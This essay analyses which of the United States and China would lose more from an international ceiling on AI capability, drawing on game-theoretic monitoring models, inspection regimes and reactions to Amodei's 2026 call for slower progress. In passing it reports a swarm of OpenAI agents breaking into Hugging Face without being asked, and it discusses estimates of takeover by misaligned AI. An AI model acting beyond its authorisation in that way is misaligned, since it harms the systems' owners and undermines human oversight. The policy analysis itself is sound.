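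The example may still exaggerate how unequal the losses would be, because it assumes that China catches up. Like a freeze, the draft would stop China from training models as large as the best American ones, while those remained on sale. If American firms kept 20 of their frontier income instead of 5, the United States would lose 48 and China 47. The losses would become unequal again if Chinese developers gradually closed the gap by copying, which is a serious possibility under an agreement that might last for decades.

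If AI capability were capped near today's level, countries could still gain a lot from using it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects that even if AI progress stopped completely now, the next 20 years would bring a change comparable to the internet, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scher and colleagues would also let specialised AI, such as self-driving software, keep improving. That exception could matter a lot to a country with many cars and factories.

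The treaty's rules on chips might slow adoption in both countries. Anyone keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips together, or the equivalent, would have to put them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many medium-sized companies that wanted to run AI on their own premises.

RAND, an American research institute, has modelled how much growth a low ceiling might prevent. It compared an economy that uses AI agents with one that limits AI to tools, and found that the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster a year on average and was nearly four times larger by 2045. A steady advantage of 3.8 points would only about double an economy's relative size in 20 years, so the fourfold figure presumably reflects some simulations with extremely fast growth. The MIRI draft would prevent less growth than a ban on agents, because companies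 could keep using today's agents. RAND also assumed that developers solve the safety problems of agents, which supporters of the draft doubt.

How long the ceiling lasts matters as much as how high it is. If the figures in the worked example are yearly averages, the United States would lose 1,260 and China 940 over 20 years under the low ceiling. Over five years under the top-expert ceiling, the United States would lose 215 and China 85. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would lift the restrictions only when several conditions were met, perhaps including a years-long record of solving safety problems.

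Only a very pessimistic view of unlimited AI, or a very high value on survival, would justify such losses. Suppose that the low ceiling removes all risk and that the risk without it is 10 per cent, the figure that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept. If a catastrophe counted as zero, the United States would lose 55 and China 40. The United States would break even if a catastrophe counted as −550, and China if it counted as −400, which aren't absurd values if the catastrophe is human extinction.

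### Plan A: a halt at top-expert level

Under Plan A, the two countries would let AI become much more capable before stopping. According to Hamamoto's guide to the scenario, *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), they reach a deal in 2029, pause training that year and restart it in 2030. By 2035 AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable. They resume a careful advance towards superintelligence in 2040.

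The complete halt therefore lasts about five years. Astral Codex Ten describes roughly ten years of work with AI at this level, a period that probably includes some of the slow progress before the halt. The plan allows the halt to continue indefinitely if researchers have not learned how to make stronger systems safe.

Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and growth in the scenario is faster than in any real economy. Hamamoto reports growth of about 50 per cent in 2032, while 80,000 Hours gives about 85 per cent by 2032–33. In the scenario, governments then worry that such rapid growth is destabilising, and they restrict compute and robots to limit it to about one doubling a year. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote from the scenario that puts world economic growth during the 2030s at roughly 200-fold, which is between seven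 and eight doublings in ten years.

Kokotajlo's explanation is that AI at this level amounts to a second workforce. It can do what human experts do, but faster and more cheaply, and it grows as quickly as factories can make chips and robots. At first, it does only desk jobs and has little effect on the whole economy. Once it outgrows the human workforce, the economy grows almost as fast as the AI workforce.

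The scenario's figures are consistent with this explanation. According to Hamamoto, AI and robots do about 20 per cent of all work by value in 2032 and about 85 per cent in 2035. The amount of AI work per unit of human work therefore rises from 0.25 to about 5.7, a 23-fold increase in three years, or about one and a half doublings a year.

Many economists would reject the idea that AI at this level makes the economy grow so fast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey in which the median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent. Even in a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, experts expected only about 4 per cent. Ten years at 4 per cent would leave an economy about 16 per cent larger than ten years at 2.5 per cent, which is far short of a 200-fold expansion. The experts disagreed mostly about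 what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how capable it would become.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* falls between these views. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030, well above the estimates of most earlier studies but far below the growth in Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi calls the plan's economic projections overly optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would still make sense with much less growth.

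In Plan A, AI becomes a commodity, which fits the assumption that frontier income mostly disappears. But American chip designers might still do very well, because the scenario has 60 billion H100 equivalents in the world by 2034, roughly 3,700 times Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. A ceiling near today's level would make most of that expansion pointless, so the height of the ceiling probably matters more to chipmakers than to AI developers.

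The worked example assumes a 5 per cent risk with a ceiling, but Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, puts the risk of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 per cent. With that figure and a 40 per cent risk without a ceiling, China's gain falls from 8 to 3 and the American loss rises from 13 to 17.

Eli Lifland, another of the plan's authors, estimates a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human interests) under Plan A, according to Hamamoto. He gives 25 per cent if companies race almost flat out, and 40 per cent if the leading American company spends part of its lead on safety. Using these as survival chances changes the results considerably:

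| Alternative to Plan A | US change under Plan A | China's change under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Near-maximum-speed race | +7 | +21 |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | −5 | +10 |

Both countries do better under Plan A than in a race. The United States loses from the deal only if it would otherwise use its lead to improve safety, so Washington's view of the deal should depend partly on what it thinks American companies would do with more time. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, and he helped to write Plan A, which does best in them.

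Nate Soares of MIRI praises Plan A as a vision of a good future but doubts that it would work as written. According to thezvi, he expects people working with AI on safety to settle on wrong answers and then press ahead. His objection is about the chance of survival. If the low ceiling removed all risk and a catastrophe counted as zero, both countries would prefer the top-expert ceiling unless its risk of catastrophe was above roughly 55 per cent. Someone who fears that Plan A would probably end in disaster would therefore choose the low ceiling, even though it forgoes most of the use value.

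### Bans on superintelligence or automated AI research alone

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. If a treaty banned only superintelligence, without Plan A's limits on progress toward it, neither country would lose much at first. American companies could keep releasing better models and would keep their income from frontier models until they approached superintelligence.

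If the limit were just below superintelligence, the eventual losses would probably resemble those under Plan A, because the limit would not be far above the level of top experts. The United States would probably reach it first and be alone there until China caught up, which would give American firms time to earn income from frontier AI and win customers.

A late ceiling is also more dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so a limit set just below superintelligence leaves little room for error. Their draft agreement would stop progress before AI can automate AI research, because that might take developers from human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years.

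A ban on automated AI research alone would slow AI progress without capping capability. People could still build stronger systems, but they would have to do more of the research themselves. Both countries would keep the benefits of using today's AI. American companies would lose the chance to turn their greater compute into a self-reinforcing lead, and DeepSeek and Alibaba would lose the method they hope will speed up their own progress.

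Suppose such a ban reduced American frontier income from 40 to 30 and the use value available from 100 to 90, and left Chinese frontier income at 10. The United States would lose 14 and China 6. Both losses are much smaller than under either ceiling, and the United States still loses more. But the ban would give less protection than a ceiling, because slower research by people could still produce dangerous AI.

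### Which inputs change the ranking

Frontier income has the most direct effect. The worked example assumes that American firms would otherwise keep 40. Some investors expect competition to remove much of that anyway. If American frontier income would be only 20 without a ceiling, the height of the ceiling decides which country loses more:

| American frontier income without a ceiling | Low ceiling: US loss, China's loss | Top-expert ceiling: US loss, China's loss |
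|---|---|---|
| 40 | 63, 47 | 43, 17 |
| 20 | 43, 47 | 23, 17 |
| 10 | 33, 47 | 13, 17 |

If American firms would keep 20, China loses more under a ceiling near today's level, and the United States loses more under a ceiling at the level of top experts. The lower ceiling rules out much more of the value from using AI, and China loses more of that value because it is the better adopter. If American firms would keep only 10, China loses more under both ceilings.

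The value of unlimited AI can also reverse the ranking. With the original frontier incomes and absorbed shares, China loses more if a ceiling rules out more than 150 of use value, which is impossible if unlimited AI is worth only 100. If it were worth 300, a top-expert ceiling worth 80 would make the United States lose 123 and China 137. This assumes that frontier income stays the same even though AI is three times as useful. If frontier income also tripled, the United States would again lose more, by 203 to 157. A government that expects extraordinary growth from superintelligence therefore also needs to consider who would collect the profits.

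Nobody can say with confidence which country's absorbed share is higher. Swapping the two shares in the worked example doesn't change which country loses more, because the difference in frontier income is so large. Which share is higher matters when American frontier income is smaller or a ceiling rules out more use value, as in the cases where China loses more, all of which require China to be the better adopter.

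The risk of catastrophe can turn a loss into a gain, but it doesn't easily change which country does better out of a ceiling. With the original shares and the same risk for both countries, China always does better out of the top-expert ceiling, because it is behind without the ceiling and ahead with it. With the shares swapped, the United States does better if the risk is 5 per cent with a ceiling and above about 70 per cent without one. AI is worth twice as much to the United States, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe.

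Better data could reduce the uncertainty in some of these inputs. Company accounts, for instance, show roughly what developers earn today. The value of AI more capable than top experts is much harder to estimate, because nobody has built such AI yet.

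## Why an unequal loss can block an agreement that helps both

A ceiling that would help both countries can still fail if one gains much more than the other. Scholars of international relations call this the relative-gains problem and have argued since the 1980s about how often it stops governments from cooperating.

### How much a rival's gain matters

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made the pessimistic case. No authority stands above states to protect them from each other, so each has to worry that today's partner will use its gains against it later. A state may therefore turn down a deal that offers it large gains if it expects its partner to gain even more. Grieco expressed this as a formula:

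U = V − k(W − V)

V is a government's own gain from the deal, W is its partner's gain, and k is the government's sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. U is the deal's value to the government after accounting for that gap. Grieco thought k is above zero even between allies, and it is presumably higher between rivals.

Suppose a ceiling is worth 10 to the United States and 18 to China (invented figures), and each country gives weight k to the difference between its own gain and its rival's. The United States then values the deal at 10 − 8k, which is negative once k exceeds 1.25. If k is 2, the United States values the deal at −6 and refuses. China, with the same k, values it at 34 because it also likes gaining more than its rival.

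Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that this formula is more lenient than Grieco's own description of how states behave. By that description, Washington would refuse any deal that gives China more, but under the formula it could accept this one if k is 1. Lieshout also complained that Grieco had neglected what happens without a deal. A state that would otherwise be destroyed would be sensible to join an alliance, even one that mostly benefits its partner.

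That second objection is important for AI because supporters of a ceiling believe the alternative could be a catastrophe. The formula can include this if it measures both gains against the future without a ceiling. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth another 20 to each country, the gains become 30 for the United States and 38 for China. China still gains 8 more, but Washington now has much more to lose by refusing, so it refuses only if k is above 3.75.

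Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell argued that relative gains matter only under certain conditions. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that they can seriously impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. With many states, one that rejects a deal because a partner would gain more may fall behind all the others that cooperate. Powell argued that a rival's larger gain matters if the rival could turn it into military force, but matters little if war would be too damaging to both. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his assumptions and that Powell had left out other reasons to care about a rival's gains.

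Snidal's result gives little reason for optimism here, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI and each mostly compares itself with the other. Powell's condition is more useful because it suggests what k depends on. Washington and Beijing should care a lot about the gap if the country with better AI could use it to coerce or defeat the other, and much less if the gap only affects which country's companies earn more.

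Nobody knows whether an AI lead could be turned into force on that scale. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that a lead could give a country lasting dominance, because the country would first have to protect itself from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation. But they warn that a rival might attack to prevent such a lead even if its fears were mistaken. The United States would also find it hard to calm those fears with a promise, because a government that sincerely promises restraint today could change its mind or lose office by the time the country is strong enough to break the promise.

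### What it takes to deter cheating

Grieco's formula doesn't cover the possibility that a country signs and then cheats. Gan models this as a game in which the United States and China, or any other leader and follower, each decide whether to pause AI development or keep advancing. In the main example, each country values its survival at 1 and complete control over what happens afterwards at 4. If both pause or both keep advancing, each gets half of that control. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

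| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances while its rival pauses | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Snidal found that relative gains matter much less in situations without this structure.

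Monitoring can deter cheating by making it risky. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the rival gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the probability of being caught is q, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Once q reaches about 32 per cent, cheating is no better than complying, which yields 2.5.

The monitors have a limited time to catch a cheat before it is too late to respond. For a cheating follower, Gan uses its catch-up time, which is 12 months at the start of the pause, and he assumes 12 months for a cheating leader too. The least monitoring that deters cheating is then

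ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ 12 = 0.032 findings a month.

This is the average rate at which monitors would discover a secret programme if there were one. At 0.032 per month, they would need 31 months on average to find it.

The countries will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, but would lose 27 from monitoring that produces one finding a month. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence requires only 0.032, so an agreement is possible.

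An agreement isn't guaranteed, because both countries will still race if each expects the other to. Under the least monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. A government that worries more about survival than average payoffs might want much closer monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence for setting the values of survival and control.

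The game also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself, even though the leader in Gan's model still wins the race after a three-year halt. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if the follower could use its temporary lead to coerce its rival, so Powell's condition applies here too.

### When the leader has to give up its advantage

Gan also considers a case where the leader has the same larger share of control in a race and during the pause, which resembles a freeze. The follower gains less from such a pause, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. With equal shares, the agreement can last almost 19 months before growing compute makes cheating too quick to deter. That falls to about 11 months if the leader has 55 per cent of control, and to about three months at 60 per cent.

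A common ceiling would be different because it would give the United States a smaller share of control than a race would. Gan does not work through this case, so the calculation below extends his formulas to it, using invented shares. Suppose the United States would have 65 per cent of control in a race and China 35 per cent, while a common ceiling would give them 50 per cent each.

A race is now worth 0.6 × (1 + 2.6) − 0.8 = 1.36 to the United States and 0.64 to China. The ceiling is still worth 2.5 to each, so the United States gains 1.14 from it and China gains 1.86. Because the United States gains less, it is harder to deter from cheating, and the least monitoring needed to deter it rises to 0.040 findings a month. The smaller gain also lowers the most monitoring the United States will accept, to 0.042.

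An agreement is still possible, but barely. If growing American compute also gave China less time to respond to American cheating, as in one of Gan's variants, the agreement would stop working after about six weeks.

The next table compares this case with others. In every case, Beijing puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40 per cent. Where Washington puts that risk at 20 per cent, it also puts the risk of catastrophe when only one country advances at 15 per cent instead of 20.

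| US and Chinese shares in a race | Shares under the ceiling | Race risk, according to Washington | Least monitoring that deters | Most that both will pay for | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50:50 | 40% | 0.032 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 65:35 | 50:50 | 40% | 0.040 | 0.042 | Barely |
| 65:35 | 55:45 | 40% | 0.035 | 0.049 | Yes |
| 65:35 | 65:35 | 40% | 0.055 | 0.049 | No |
| 50:50 | 50:50 | 20% | 0.060 | 0.033 | No |
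| 65:35 | 50:50 | 20% | 0.099 | 0.016 | No |

If the ceiling preserves the whole American advantage, at 65:35, China blocks the agreement. It still gains 1.32 from the ceiling, but that is too little to make compliance attractive on terms it will accept. A ceiling that leaves the United States with 55 per cent works much better than one that preserves all of its advantage or none of it, so terms that let the leader keep part of its advantage, or compensate it for the rest, could make an agreement possible.

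Washington's view of the race risk has an even larger effect. The United States loses 0.54 by falling from 65 to 50 per cent of control, whatever it thinks the risk is. Leaving that loss aside, it would gain 1.68 from the ceiling if it puts the risk at 40 per cent, but only 0.96 if it puts the risk at 20 per cent. Its net gain would be 1.14 in the first case and 0.42 in the second.

In the second case, both countries would still be better off under the ceiling than in a race, but they can't reach an agreement. The United States would pay for only 0.016 findings a month, but deterring it from cheating would take 0.099. At 20 per cent, the United States fears a race less, so China's threat to restart one would deter it less. Monitoring would have to cost less than a sixth as much for the agreement to work.

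The risk of a race also affects whether an agreement is possible. A 20 per cent risk rules one out even when the countries would have equal shares in a race. The higher the risk, the more inequality the leader will tolerate. With the other figures from the main example, a United States that puts the race risk at 40 per cent would accept an equal split of control if it expected up to about 66 per cent of control in a race. At 30 per cent risk, it would accept an equal split only if it expected no more than about 53 per cent.

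More fear of a race doesn't always help an agreement work, though. Gan also tries the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race brings an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather let the cheating continue than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research during the pause have made a race more survivable. An agreement can work here only between about the sixth and tenth months.

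### What inspectors would learn

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out what inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider the cost of inspectors negligible compared with the cost of arming or fighting, and instead blame many failures of arms control on the information that inspections reveal.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. If inspections revealed nothing else of military use, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The main results also hold when both countries can arm, as the online appendix shows.

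Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

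AI is much harder to count from outside than warships. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when the restricted technology closely resembles civilian technology. A data centre secretly training a forbidden model could look much like one serving customers, so inspectors might need to see what its chips are doing.

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections threaten a country more if its government controls the press and little about it is already public, and if the military, rather than civilian companies, runs the sites. China has more to fear than the United States on press control and openness. The two countries differ less clearly on who runs the sites, because private companies build most of the leading models in both.

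American AI companies also have military ties. Patell and Guest note that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have received US military awards worth up to $200 million, and that Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Chinese inspectors at these companies might learn about American military plans as well as commercial models.

Inspections could also be more dangerous for China because it has fewer chips. Weisiger argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that monitoring is harder to combine with security when the forces involved are small. He is writing about weapons, but the same could apply to computing. If inspectors mapped every large data centre in both countries, China would lose a larger share of its capacity than the United States would from the sabotage of a single site.

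Inspections of models would still expose the United States more than China, because leading American developers keep their models secret. If inspectors passed on American training methods, they would also speed up the spillover that helps China catch up.

China probably has more to hide overall, but the United States might be the first to refuse inspections because it has less to gain from the agreement. In the 65:35 example with a 40 per cent race risk, the least burdensome monitoring that would suffice uses up nearly all of the American gain, leaving about 0.06, compared with about 0.78 for China. If inspections exposed secrets worth 0.1 to each country, China would still sign but the United States would not.

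Better technology could reduce this exposure. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove what the chip has been used for. If two blocs don't trust each other, each could design its own processor, and the chip would lock unless both gave the same output. Inspectors might then be able to check compliance without seeing the models. The blocs would still need to trust the casing that protects the processors from tampering, and Aarne and Petrie think existing protections may not be good enough.

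### When both countries overrate their losses

So far, we have assumed that the two countries agree on how much control each would have in a race. They might disagree, because AI is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could even go to war because both expect to win.

The same optimism could prevent an agreement. Suppose Washington and Beijing each expect 70 per cent of control in a race, which can't be true of both, and a ceiling would give them 50 per cent each. With the other figures from Gan's main example, each expects 1.48 from a race and gains only 1.02 from the ceiling. Deterring them would take 0.044 findings a month, but they would support only 0.038, so the agreement would fail. If both correctly expected 50 per cent from a race, it would succeed easily.

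Each government may also hear more about its own losses than about its rival's. American officials hear from companies whose valuations depend on future models, while Chinese officials hear from developers who hope to overtake them. Neither group has much reason to explain what the other country would give up. Officials in Washington could easily conclude that China would lose little from a ceiling, while those in Beijing conclude that it would lock in American dominance.

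Better measurements of capability might correct some of these mistakes, but neither government would have much reason to trust the other's figures. A government might get better terms by exaggerating its losses, so its public complaints may not show how much it really expects to lose from a ceiling.

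## How Washington and Beijing read the proposals of 2026

Neither government has publicly answered a proposal for a common ceiling. The closest indication of how they might respond is the reaction to Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for slower progress, which critics in each country said would help the other.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it could increasingly help build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

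Amodei thought that even an extra year or two would let researchers make AI much safer, and he wanted to gain that time without giving up the American lead. But the lead is only about half a year, so American companies could not safely delay that long on their own. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. In February 2025, he had already told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead might use six months of its lead to work on safety. The same share of today's lead, a quarter, would be about six weeks.

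Amodei therefore also asked Washington to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that Washington should "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted action against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. He expected these steps, if done well, to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

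Under Amodei's plan, American companies would agree to slow down, while Chinese companies would be forced to. Negotiation with China is the last of the plan's three steps, although he says the steps need not happen strictly in order. In his second essay, of 30 November, he still wanted Washington to seek coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls".

Support came mostly from inside the industry. Amodei's first essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind also backed him.

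### American reactions

Trump rejected the idea on 14 September, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium the next day and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought that AI companies should answer for what they create, but that America had to stay ahead of China.

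Others in Washington objected for reasons that had little to do with China. Democratic congressman Greg Casar thought Amodei's proposals were too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Their bill is closer to a ceiling than anything Amodei has proposed, but an American law would not bind China.

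David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of using regulation to eliminate competitors. According to the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, he said the company's lobbyists wanted the rules to cover models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Frontier models use about a hundred times as much, so the rules could also apply to start-ups that adapt someone else's open-weight model.

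Johnson's opinion may soon matter less, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh notes. But Trump will still be president, and any agreement with China would need his support.

### Chinese reactions

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody's interests, The Straits Times reported. He didn't say which country a slowdown would help.

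State newspapers were more direct. In an editorial the same day, China Daily called the slowdown "self-serving" and said support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk was part of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it said the two countries should cooperate on problems neither could manage alone, and it welcomed the planned talks on AI safety.

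A Global Times commentary went further, calling the plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in the translation Alberto quotes. In a magazine article that weekend, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, complained that some countries were using national security as an excuse to restrict access to advanced technology. The Insider, relaying a Washington Post report, presents this as a response to the slowdown proposal, but the words it quotes are about export controls, and Chen had probably finished the article before Amodei's essay came out.

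Some reports made Beijing's response sound more official than it was. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, although it came from the Global Times commentary. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that America wanted technological hegemony. But according to the Global Times article Stan cites, the ministry was responding to American accusations about distillation, days before the essay appeared. Guo's vague statement is therefore better evidence of Beijing's official position than these stronger remarks.

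Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The objection is fair, because Beijing has little reason to help enforce a slowdown meant to leave China further behind. Amodei's supporters could reply that a China with fewer chips would have less to lose by accepting limits, and so more reason to negotiate.

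Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, says AI companies exaggerate the danger of their technology because it makes them look like strategic infrastructure, which raises their valuations. This might explain why a company talks about danger, but it's a poor explanation for wanting a real ceiling, which would rule out much of the growth investors are paying for.

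The Global Times chose these experts, so they may not represent Chinese expert opinion. Some prominent Chinese scientists favour limits on AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang joined Western researchers in declaring that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Their rule wouldn't cap capability, because people could keep approving improvements. But it is meant to keep people in control of the process, as is the speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei now wants in American law.

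### Why each side thought the other would profit

The critics were mostly judging different plans. In the table below, the United States starts six months ahead and the speeds are invented. The figures are months of progress at the earlier pace.

| Over two years | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States halves its speed and China carries on as before | 12 | 24 | −6 |
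| The United States halves its speed and containment cuts China's to 30% | 12 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Both advance at full speed to a common ceiling | 12 | 18 | 0 |

Trump and Johnson seem to have feared the first outcome, and Chinese critics the second, in which the American lead almost doubles. Neither fear applies to a common ceiling that both countries obey.

The first outcome is also less likely than many American politicians assume, because China learns from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't closely follow American developers. If American companies held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

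The American advantage in compute could also reduce what the United States would lose by slowing down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates this advantage at nine to one, or a little over three doublings. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, American companies could give up half their compute and still be more than two doublings ahead.

Parrack also considers whether China could pool its compute while American companies could not. If five American companies split the American total equally, each would have only 1.8 times the compute of a single Chinese project that used all of China's. Export controls might also fail, which would reduce the American lead in total compute.

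If this research is right, American officials are overestimating how much the United States would lose from a slowdown. That finding does not apply to a common ceiling, because China would eventually reach it and catch up with the United States.

### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In Washington in late September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, they agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

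The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name makes them sound closer to a ceiling than they are, because Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On 28 September Guo called the talks an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

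The topics of the US-China AI dialogue are narrower than its name suggests. Bessent said the talks could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control and ways of keeping cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

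Even the incident channel needs much more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

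On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. American-owned companies are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day.

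In September, Amodei had asked for action on remote access to chips. By December, Washington had also endorsed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, through a voluntary accord with leading American firms. But it had not required anyone to slow down, so it had adopted part of the plan to hold China back without adopting the limits on American progress. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States would keep trying to contain China whether or not American companies slowed down.

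Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, had predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and if that is accurate, Ma's prediction was too strong. But outsiders would find the delay hard to check, and Beijing has no reason to take Anthropic's word for it.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails",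 but the fuller accounts of the meeting don't mention one.

The incident channel was still only an agreement in principle, and its scope was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials had planned a round of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether they held it separately from the summit. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither government had announced any discussion of a capability ceiling.

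### Real estimates or bargaining

The tone of Chinese statements changed quickly in September. Guo complained about fearmongering ten days before the Washington summit, then praised the AI dialogue a few days after it. China's potential losses from a slowdown had changed little in those two weeks, so the new tone probably had more to do with diplomacy.

Beijing had reason to criticise Amodei's plan whether it expected to gain or lose from a ceiling. Describing a slowdown as containment supports its case against chip controls, and complaining might win it concessions. To use invented figures, suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that Beijing would criticise the plan if it expected to lose, and an 80 per cent chance if it expected to gain. Someone who had thought both expectations equally likely should then, after hearing the criticism, put the chance that Beijing expects to lose at only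 53 per cent.

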